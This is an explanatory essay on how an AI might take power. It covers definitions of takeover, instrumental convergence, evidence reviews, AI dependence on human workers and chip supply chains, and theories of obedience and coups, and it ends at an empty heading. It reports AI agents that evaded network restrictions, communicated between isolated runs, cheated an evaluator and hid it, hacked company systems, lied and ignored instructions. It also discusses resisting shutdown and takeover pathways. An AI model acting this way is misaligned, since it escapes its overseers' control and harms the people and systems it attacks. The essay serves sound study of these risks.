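# How an AI Might Take Power: Pathways, Setbacks and the Need for Human Cooperation

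## What an AI takeover would be

An AI takeover is a process, fast or slow, by which one or more AI systems gain control over human affairs that people did not knowingly grant and cannot take back. Computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped produce. No takeover has happened, but there are many arguments about how one might, and a smaller number of relevant experiments and incidents.

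The definition excludes control that people knowingly granted, as when a city puts its traffic lights under software. It also excludes control that people could take back, as when an engineer shuts down a rogue program.

Two other dangers are often confused with takeover. In one, people might use AI to seize power for themselves, as plotters in a coup could, and humans would still rule at the end. In the other, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, companies, governments and households hand decisions to AI one after another, without anyone seizing power, until people can no longer steer the result. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, sets both aside and uses "takeover" only for cases where AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so.

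Disempowerment is the wider term for people losing the ability to decide what happens to them, whether or not anyone seized power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea furthest. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

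A real case might fit more than one of these categories. An officer who overthrew a government with the help of AI systems could later find that the systems no longer followed orders, and the coup would then have been the first stage of an AI takeover. Most researchers who test AI systems use another term, "loss of control", for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. A takeover is a severe case of loss of control. An AI that copied itself to a hidden server and stayed there would be out of control, but it would not have taken over because it would not rule anyone.

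### Why an AI might seek power

Most takeover scenarios start with a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Developers train modern systems on examples and feedback rather than writing their aims line by line, and they cannot fully predict what a system will pursue. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. Developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, models trained on people's feedback became more persuasive to those people but no more accurate. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

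An argument known as instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2012, connects cases like the misplaced coin to an AI takeover. Some things help with almost any aim, including money, computing power, continued operation and freedom from interference. A system that picks its actions because they promote a goal therefore has a reason to acquire these things, whatever the goal is. It often has a reason to want more of them, since more money usually buys more of the goal. It also has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't pursue its goal once people have switched it off. If its goal includes no concern for people, the goal itself does not rule out harming them along the way.

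Every step of this is disputed. Bales himself guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts parts of the argument and partly because he expects people to act against the risk. Training might instil firm limits on the means a system will use, and its aims might be narrow. A system whose only goal is to advise on one stock trade within the next minute would gain little from great wealth and nothing from controlling a government. The case for worry is much stronger for what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales and can always be better achieved with more resources. He treats whether AI systems will have such goals as an open empirical question. Leading scientists also disagree. Yann LeCun has called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared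 the 2018 Turing Award with him, take it seriously.

### What people would lose

Bales argues that an AI becoming very powerful would not automatically make people powerless. He distinguishes power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, from power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things. One party's illegitimate power over another always comes at the other's expense, but power-to need not. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich while patients gain years of life. The argument from instrumental convergence concerns power-to, so moving directly from "AI systems will seek power" to "people will lose theirs" confuses the two senses.

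A sounder argument has to show how people would lose out when an AI gains power, and Bales finds two ways this could happen. An AI might want power over people because their labour is useful to it, or because people left free could shut it down or build a rival. Alternatively, it might use up the resources people live on, such as land, energy and materials, without trying to control anyone. In the extreme version, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made famous, it would even use the atoms in human bodies.

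People's losses in an AI takeover could take three forms. Bales calls illegitimate power over people *domination*. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the capacity to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter, relationships and meaningful work. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. One of these losses can happen without another. If AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy and left people in charge of a flourishing Earth, people would be disenfranchised on the largest scale but could still live well. An AI that grew rich and hired people on good terms could direct a great deal of human work without incapacitating anyone.

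Domination also depends on a balance of abilities. An AI that is too weak cannot gain power over people, while one that is strong enough does not need their labour or fear their anger. Bales calls the range between these the Goldilocks zone, where an AI can overpower people but still needs them or has reason to fear them. He is unsure that the zone exists, since any system able to dominate people might already be able to do without them. If it does exist, human cooperation matters most there, because people still have something to withhold.

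Even inside the zone, an AI would have reason to use force only if it expected to gain more that way than through trade. War harms the winner too. People under attack would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and if several powerful systems were competing, people could ally with some against others. Bales concludes that AI power could disempower people in various ways, but that the most radical forms require extremely strong assumptions, namely that the systems are far more capable than humans, have broadly scoped goals and pursue power without limit. He judges the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and the matter unsettled.

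### Decisive and major strategic advantage

In 2014, Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough to allow complete domination of the world. Much of the debate has been about whether an AI could ever get one. Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, considers this question too narrow, because an AI could cause a catastrophe without dominating the world. For example, it might launch an attack that killed a large part of humanity and destroyed the AI as well. Sotala therefore adds a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. He defines a catastrophic risk as one that could do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more.

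An AI could reach the lower threshold without being superhuman in every field. Enough skill in one crucial field might be sufficient, and Sotala concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How much skill the AI would need depends on the defences in place at the time. Ordinary human intelligence is enough in some positions, since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. An AI might also act before it could rule, for instance if it expected a rival system to act first. A failed attempt could weaken institutions so much that they handled the next out-of-control system worse.

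The two thresholds also differ in what they require of people, because destruction can be over in days while domination has to last. To stay in power, an AI would need somebody or something to keep the power stations running and carry out its orders for years. Good evidence that an AI could not rule would therefore be weak evidence that it could not do enormous harm.

### Where AI systems stand in late 2026

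Bengio and colleagues hold that a loss of control would require AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a setting that gives them the access to do so. On evidence published before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities. Agents could not work on their own for long enough, because they failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and coped badly with unexpected obstacles, although the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They could not reliably persist against attempts to stop them, and had trouble with steps such as the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. Most importantly, no system could combine the relevant skills in sequence over long periods in the real world. In laboratories, models had shown rudimentary forms of behaviours such as deceiving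 overseers, but they usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) evaluates the quality of 19 studies of eight properties that threat models treat as necessary for loss of control. Three members of the team scored each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment.

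| Property | Meaning | Assessments for / against | Rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting alone towards goals | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a wrong goal that happened to fit the training | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
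| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the reward | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to gain an end | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues rate loss of control as "weakly plausible" overall. The rating is not a probability. It means that evidence for the risk exists but has serious flaws. No study scored high on whether its results would hold outside the experiment, and perhaps no study of the most dangerous properties could do so responsibly. Uuk and colleagues also do not refute the theoretical case for the risk, which includes a 2021 proof that most reward functions make it optimal for a learning agent to keep its options open, a form of power.

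The two reviews disagree about situational awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence as leaning against situational awareness, because a model may recognise a published test from memory without knowing anything about itself. They say this rating is fragile and that more generous scoring could reverse it. The distinction matters less for safety testing, because a model that recognises a test in either way can behave differently during it.

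Both reviews rest on old systems. Uuk and colleagues covered models released up to mid-2025, and events in 2026 have made part of this account out of date. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the independent research institute METR examined the agents that leading AI companies use internally. It assessed their means, motive and opportunity for what it calls a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the institute's conclusion that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

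Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. METR's investigators found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board to get past a hacking test. In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts the incident among the clearest real-world warnings so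 far. The panel notes that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

Reports of smaller failures, such as lying and ignoring instructions, are also rising. The UK government-funded Loss of Control Observatory logged more than 300 in July, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). But the number of reports also grows as more people use AI and watch it more closely, so it is a poor measure of how the systems themselves are changing.

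In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried in November to turn such warning signs into a forecast. They scored 13 models on misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, reasoning that danger requires all three at once. The product correlated at 0.84 with how often each model completed a harmful task in simulation without the monitor noticing. Capability alone did not explain the differences, since GPT-5.2 did this far less often than the similarly capable Gemini 3 Pro. The correlation somewhat overstates how well the method predicts, because the team built the simulations from the same traits it had scored. Huang and colleagues describe loss of control as a failure that has not yet fully materialised.

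The later work does not change the main judgement of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: nobody has shown that an existing system could escape human control for good, let alone govern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats that judgement but cites the Safety Report for it, so it adds no independent support. The picture of bad behaviour as crude and confined to the laboratory is now out of date. Estimates of the odds of a catastrophe collected in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* range from Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to LeCun's "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton, whose estimate is 10 to 20%, calls all such numbers wild guesses.

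These studies measure AI systems, but whether a misaligned AI could take power and keep it depends just as much on people: what the AI would still need from them, how it could get their work and obedience, and how it might lose what it had gained. These factors also determine when, if ever, an attempt would be worth making for the AI.

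## What AI systems physically need from people

AI systems run on machines that people power, repair and replace. An AI that took power today would need millions of workers, because no existing robots could do their jobs. Researchers' estimates of how long this will last range from less than ten years to forever. This matters because an AI that needs workers would endanger itself by killing them.

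### The supply chain behind a running model

Electricity is the most urgent need. Data centres draw it from an outside grid, and AI Impacts, a research group, notes that people run the grid's power stations, replace the many parts that break and make the new ones. Nobody has tested how long a national grid would run with no one at work. It is much more likely to last days or weeks than years, because stations that burn coal or gas need steady deliveries of fuel, and a fault can spread if no one isolates it. Backup generators at a data centre would usually add hours or a few days. Solar panels can last for decades, but someone has to wire them to the chips and repair the equipment around them. To do without people, an AI would need robots that could refuel power stations, repair lines outdoors and make spare parts.

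Inside a data centre, technicians replace failed servers and maintain the cooling. With steady power, a site could probably run unattended for months while its machines failed one by one, but if the cooling stopped, the chips would overheat and shut down within minutes. Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026) counts a few thousand major sites, linked across oceans by about 600 undersea cable systems. These cables carry roughly 99% of internet traffic between continents, and ships' crews repair them when they break. Losing them would largely cut off an AI's copies on one continent from those on another, though each could keep running. Expanding this infrastructure also requires skilled tradespeople, and CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* lists the need for them among the critical areas for American AI policy.

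The chips wear out too. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years, though gentle use might extend that considerably. Replacements come from fabs, the factories that etch circuits onto silicon wafers. Machines already carry the wafers between steps, but the South Korean newspaper ETNews reports in *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (2026) that people still maintain the equipment, supply parts and manage the facilities. A fab without staff would probably stop within days or weeks, as machines went out of adjustment and gases and chemicals ran low.

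Further up the supply chain, fewer places can do the work. The most advanced chips need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them, in Veldhoven. Installed machines can work for years, but only if engineers service them. Globaia also publishes a map of about 400 mines, plants, fabs and offices that AI depends on. The places it highlights include Veldhoven and Spruce Pine in North Carolina, a source of very pure quartz. A handful of countries supply most of the rare earths, gallium and quartz that chip factories use. Existing stocks might last weeks or months. After that, an AI would need automated mining, refining, precision engineering and transport in many countries at once.

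Much of the skill in this chain is tacit knowledge that experienced workers have but nobody has written down. Engineers pass it on through apprenticeship and practice, and AI Impacts notes that other organisations have found it difficult to copy. An AI that lost every human worker could therefore keep running on its existing chips for years, but only if it secured a supply of electricity within days or weeks.

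### Why killing everyone would backfire today

In 2023, AI Impacts used this dependence to answer a claim by Yudkowsky. He had written that losing a conflict with a highly capable AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts replied that both sides can lose, because if everyone died in a society like today's, the AI would lose its electricity and chip supply, and with them any chance of achieving its goals.

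A clever enough AI might work out how to run the whole chain itself. AI Impacts accepts this but doubts that the AI could be confident of it without trying. Even robots with perfect hands would not guarantee success, since most people have good hands and still find it hard to learn a trade. An AI that killed everyone before testing its skills would be risking its own future.

An AI could test those skills beforehand, but people would be more likely to notice. AI Impacts thinks it would be much easier to discover that an AI is making semiconductors or running its own power grid than that it is lying about its aims. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2023 because chipmakers have begun to automate such jobs openly, and an AI would not need to test its skills in secret if a company paid for public tests.

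An AI could also force or persuade skilled workers to serve it until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts considers this much harder than winning over a small, chosen group, because the workers are spread around the world and the AI would need all the relevant ones to cooperate. It probably wouldn't need all of them, since many workplaces can run for a while without some of their staff, but the claim does hold for places like Veldhoven, which have no substitute.

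Some AI systems might not care whether they survived. AI Impacts argues that the usual case for an AI killing everyone assumes the AI has long-term goals. An AI without such goals, it says, would have less reason to gather resources or remove people. AI Impacts still takes the danger seriously, because some humans kill others and then themselves. A forum post, *One does not simply replace the humans*, adds that even an AI that wanted only to kill would usually want to survive long enough to check that nobody was left.

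One commenter on the AI Impacts post accepts that an AI would need people for some time, but argues that the post overstates the difficulties and misses obvious partial workarounds because it doesn't approach the problem as an AI trying to solve it would. It is easy to think of some workarounds, such as running only a few copies of the AI on solar power. Robots could collect chips and panels that people had left behind, and the AI could run the chips gently to make them last. Later it might make cruder chips by methods too slow to be profitable for a company. With these workarounds an AI might survive without people, but that would depend mostly on having robots good enough to do the collecting and mending, and enough of them to build more before they broke down.

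Replies to the same post on the forum LessWrong, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, raise other doubts. One reader argues that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would already have secured its independence. If so, the dependence AI Impacts describes protects people only until AI can do without them. Another expects that even a greedy AI would keep some humans for several generations, because that would take the fewest resources. A third worries about a weaker system that seizes computers, communications and power without thinking ahead, does enormous damage, and then has nobody left to do maintenance. Needing people would not deter such a system from harming them, because it would not recognize the need in time.

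### When AI might stop needing people

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR defined in January 2026 the point at which this dependence would end. She describes a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, along with the chips, robots and industry supporting them, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems might at first fit more copies onto existing hardware by improving their software, but besides keeping the power on, they would eventually have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips, and build data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would need new materials and energy sources, and protection against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

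Cotra's definition depends on what people have automated as well as on what AI can do. An AI system that could run every power station would not count if people still ran them. She expects the AI industry to automate its own work within a couple of years of being able to, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to do so. She wrote that self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and was more likely than not to arrive within ten. In Planned Obsolescence, she gave it a 2.5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, nothing close to it exists.

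The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks her forecast much too early. In their debate, Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, gave these estimates:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Unlikely |
| Within 20 years | No separate figure | Under 10% |
| Median | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure | 10–20% |

Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about robot bodies. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because they have bad "brains", which AI progress could fix quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are bad too. The human hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely, while robots that can dance still struggle to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record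 what a human hand feels, so they have no such data for training robots. She also gave the usual reply that self-driving cars make up for having cameras worse than eyes by adding radar and lidar, and robot hands might likewise use other sensors. Neither Cotra nor Lee claimed to settle the question, but Cotra said she would want to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million, because that would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or cost.

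Lee emphasizes repair even more. A human body can work for decades in varied conditions, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying. His caution comes from Starship's delivery robots, which worked well when he saw them six years earlier. He expected them to spread everywhere, but they still have not, and he suspects that maintenance and thin profit margins held them back. He also expects companies to prefer simple machines that do most of a job, with a person bringing them parts and fixing them when they break. Such machines can automate 99% of a task and still require a worker at every site.

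They disagree less about manufacturing. Cotra asked whether, once good robots exist and output doubles every year, the trend could be extrapolated, as people do with solar panels. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably as production grows, but thought that going from a first working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years. That period would begin only when someone built a robot that could do what a person can, and he sees no sign that anyone is close.

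Lee offered a thought experiment about tacit knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replied that companies would train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems might learn it themselves from books and trial and error. Lee was unsure that automation would be profitable, because he doubted that workers were what limited a fab's output. Cotra answered that demand for AI chips was outrunning what the chipmaker TSMC could supply, which would push the industry to expand as fast as it could.

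Part of the remaining disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about inventions that would make robots unnecessary. Cotra thinks far more capable AI could direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades. He notes that aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, yet nobody knows how to build a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Evidence about factories and robots has little bearing on this possibility, so even if Lee is right about robots, self-sufficient AI could come sooner than he expects.

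### Robots and chip factories in 2026

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number is now rising rapidly. The research firm Counterpoint counted about 16,000 installations in 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*) and more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026 (reported in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, December 4, 2026).

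Other counts for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one global estimate of 19,100 and a Chinese industry group's figure of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) cites a global total of nearly 25,000 from the market research firm IDC. In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, Liao Yifan (2026) reports a figure of more than 40,000 for China from the head of another Chinese industry body. All of these sources report that output has risen steeply or grown several times over.

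If makers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year, the total ever shipped will pass 100 million, the low end of Lee's range, in 2036, about when Cotra's ten years run out. IDC (2026) expects slower growth, with just over 510,000 shipments in 2030, compared with 800,000 under yearly doubling. In either case, many early robots would have worn out by the time the later ones arrived.

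The robots' uses matter more than their number. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) found that more than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Only 13%, or about 2,900 robots worldwide, went to manufacturing, and 5% went to warehouses and logistics. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots serving the public in parks, shops and similar places, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). AgiBot, the largest maker, said in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that building a prototype and maintaining robots over the long term are entirely separate challenges. The figures support Cotra on how fast production can grow, but they do little to answer Lee's doubts about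 hands and repair.

Evidence from chip making supports Cotra on the incentive to automate. TSMC is building about 20 fabs at once and still cannot meet demand, according to ETNews' *TSMC 장비 조달 수요, 반년 만에 1.9배 늘어* (2026). Samsung has set up a team to put robots in its fabs, and Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects it to start with preventive maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers. ETNews reports that Samsung plans to evaluate the technology in 2027 and introduce robots from 2028. Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance to pave way for unmanned factories* that Samsung and its rivals SK Hynix and Micron are agreeing on common charging standards for fab robots.

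Samsung is also collecting the kind of data that could help an AI learn the work. It has built a platform that shares production data with its equipment and parts suppliers in real time, as groundwork for fabs without workers, according to TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026). Such data may show which settings prevent a fault, though probably not everything an engineer notices while repairing a machine. Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, links the plan to a costly dispute over bonuses. If Samsung succeeds, its workers will be less able to stop production by striking. That ability would also be one of people's main protections against an AI that needed them, and companies may remove it for ordinary business reasons, without any AI planning it.

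### An AI that directs human workers

An AI could rule long before it became self-sufficient if people did the physical work on its instructions. Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. The workers would need no special training because the AI would supply the expertise. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost, but he doubts that people would put up with it.

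Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people such an AI would need. Cotra suggested that it might need only thousands, working alongside millions of robots and doing the odd jobs that machines could not. Lee thought it would need tens of millions, because mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces are spread across the world, and a robot that can do 99% of a job in a Chilean mine still needs someone in Chile for the rest. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, so the two differ mainly over how far automation could reduce that number. She calls for a detailed count of how many people each part of the chain needs, but no one has done this.

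The number of people an AI needs determines how much support it would have to win. It could not secretly recruit or threaten tens of millions of people, but it might manage a few thousand. Cotra warns that a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern once the AI needs only thousands or hundreds. If these people had rare skills, any of them could do great damage to the AI's plans by refusing to work, but if the AI supplied the skills itself, it could replace them with almost anyone.

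An AI could use people who don't know they are helping it. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, pointed out that workers in an Amazon warehouse already take items from shelves and pack them as a computer directs, so they might not notice if a rogue AI took over the computer. But packing boxes is much simpler than repairing a chip machine by following instructions through an earpiece, and a warehouse has managers who can switch the system off.

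### What dependence rules out

An AI system that understood its position and had long-term goals would have a strong reason not to exterminate humanity while AI systems still needed people to maintain them. It would also struggle to build an army quickly in secret. Lee argued in Understanding AI that large factories need permits, skilled workers and raw materials, and that people would work out what they were building and report it. A remote island would need ports and airports before any factory could open. This argument applies to a takeover that starts from nothing, and is much weaker where people have already given AI control of factories or weapons.

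An AI's dependence on people would protect some of them more than others. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers would not need the labour of all eight billion people. Those workers would still need food, medicine, transport and spare parts from others, so any disaster that killed most people would probably break the supply chain. But each advance in automation reduces the number of people whose deaths would harm the AI. An AI that expected to become self-sufficient could keep people alive until then and kill them afterwards.

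An AI could depend on human workers and still rule them, as human rulers always have. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep robust control while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. Such an AI would be in Bales's Goldilocks zone, able to overpower people but still in need of them, and its rule would last only while enough workers kept obeying.

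## Why rulers need obedience, and what coups show

A ruler whose orders nobody carries out has lost power, even if he keeps his title. Several theories of politics start from this fact. Coups test it, because soldiers and officials then have only hours to decide whose orders to follow. An AI that wanted to rule would also need people to obey it, unless machines could carry out its orders instead.

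### The obedience theory of power

In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily. Because the governed always have force on their side, he concluded that rulers have only opinion to support them, under the harshest military government as well as the freest. A Roman emperor could force unarmed subjects to obey, but he had to win over the guards he used against them.

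Hume argued that a tyrant cannot rule by fear alone, because he is one man and can overpower only a few people by his own strength. The rest of his power comes from what people think of him, or from what they believe others think. Someone who hates the tyrant will still obey if he expects his neighbours to obey and the guards to punish him. This argument assumes a ruler with a single human body, so it would not apply to an AI that could direct thousands of armed machines itself.

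The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned Hume's observation into a strategy of resistance in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He listed what rulers draw on: belief in their right to rule, the number of people who help them, those people's skills, habits of obedience, control of property and money, and the means to punish. All of these depend on cooperation, even punishment, which requires police and jailers. Sharp concluded that a population can bring down a ruler by withdrawing its help, and he catalogued 198 ways to do so, from boycotts to strikes by civil servants.

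The theory has two weak points. First, people have to refuse together, which is hard to arrange, because a clerk who stops work alone loses his job and the government barely notices. Second, a ruler may be able to do without the people he oppresses if he can pay others to obey him. General Abdourahamane Tiani, who took power in Niger in a 2023 coup, survived a coup attempt by his own soldiers on the night of 28–29 August 2026. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup* describes him as relying on Russia's Africa Corps to suppress the plotters. Tiani still needed obedience, but he could get some of it from Russians. Foreign troops are a rough precedent for AI soldiers, because both could let a ruler survive after his own soldiers turn on him.

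In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory, an attempt to identify whose obedience a ruler needs. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the smallest part of the selectorate whose support is enough to keep the ruler in office. A ruler who satisfies the coalition can ignore everyone else. He can simply pay a coalition of a few dozen officers, but the cheapest way to please a coalition of millions of voters is to provide things they all share, such as roads and safety.

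Loyalty costs a ruler least when he needs a small coalition and can draw it from a large selectorate, because he can then easily replace any supporter. In a simplified example, a ruler has $10 million a year to spend and needs 100 supporters. A challenger could promise each of them an equal share, $100,000 a year, but might drop them after he had won. If he picked his lasting coalition at random from a selectorate of 10,000, each supporter would have a 1% chance of a place, so the promise would be worth $1,000 a year on average. The ruler could outbid it for a little over $100,000 in all and keep the rest. With a selectorate of 200, each supporter's chance would rise to 50%, and the ruler would have to pay more than $5 million.

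Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of the book's evidence came from a statistical mistake, and that coalition size explained less once they corrected it. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors replied with new tests that they said supported the theory. The basic distinction holds either way. An AI might need tens of millions of people to keep its machines running, but if it could replace any one of them, none could bargain alone. The people it would have to satisfy are those with weapons or rare skills, and any other small group that could stop it by refusing to cooperate.

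### Coups as coordination games

For such people, the safest choice usually depends on what the others choose. The political scientist Naunihal Singh built a theory of coups on this idea in *Seizing Power*, using 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana joined the side they expected to win, for their own sake and that of their soldiers, and said that their political beliefs had little to do with the choice. Both sides in a coup want to rule the country without ruining it, so they rarely fight to the end. Singh rejected earlier accounts that treated coups as battles, won by the stronger or more skilful side, or as elections, won by the side with more support.

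A coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Officers can seldom tell who is winning during a coup, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses the danger of guessing wrong. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that the outcome is already settled, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. They seize the main broadcasting station, and Singh thinks they should use it to announce that the army has joined them, whether or not this is true, and not waste time explaining their reasons. Senior generals do this best because they have the contacts and the standing to be believed. Singh found that coups with higher-ranking leaders were more likely to succeed.

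A small example shows how a false claim can make itself true. Ten officers command the units in a capital, and two of them start a coup. Each of the other eight will join only if enough colleagues have done so. Two of them require four others on the coup's side, two require five, and the last four require six, seven, eight and nine. The outcome depends on how many officers they believe have joined:

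| Believed number | Who joins first | What happens once the true number is known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nobody | The two plotters are alone and the coup fails |
| 4 | The two who require four | Each finds only three others there and leaves, so the coup fails |
| 5 | The four who require four or five | Each finds five others there and stays, then the remaining four join one by one |

In the example, a rumour of four supporters fails while a rumour of five brings in the whole garrison, even though the plot starts with two people in both cases and nobody changes their opinion of the government. The government can use the same tactic by persuading the officers that the plotters are alone.

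Public opinion is a poor guide to whether a coup will happen. In Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, the reviewer recalls predicting that Lesotho was unlikely to have a coup because its citizens overwhelmingly rejected military rule. After an exchange with Singh, the reviewer concedes that this reasoning was wrong.

But Singh also holds that ideology and street protests hardly matter. The historian Danny Orbach disputes this in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950, after several revealing coups in Europe and East Asia. In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers led by junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided commanders seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt. Because officers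 regarded him as divine, no one with influence could keep supporting the rebels. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station and broadcast their claim to power, much as Singh would have advised. The coup failed after President Erdogan responded through a smartphone, crowds surrounded the tanks and every major opposition party condemned it.

These cases fit the coordination theory better than they fit Singh's stronger claims. Crowds and beliefs about right and wrong both influence what officers expect their colleagues to do. An emperor's order works partly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Turkey also shows how much harder it has become to control what officers hear, now that a single station no longer reaches everyone at once.

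### How often coups succeed

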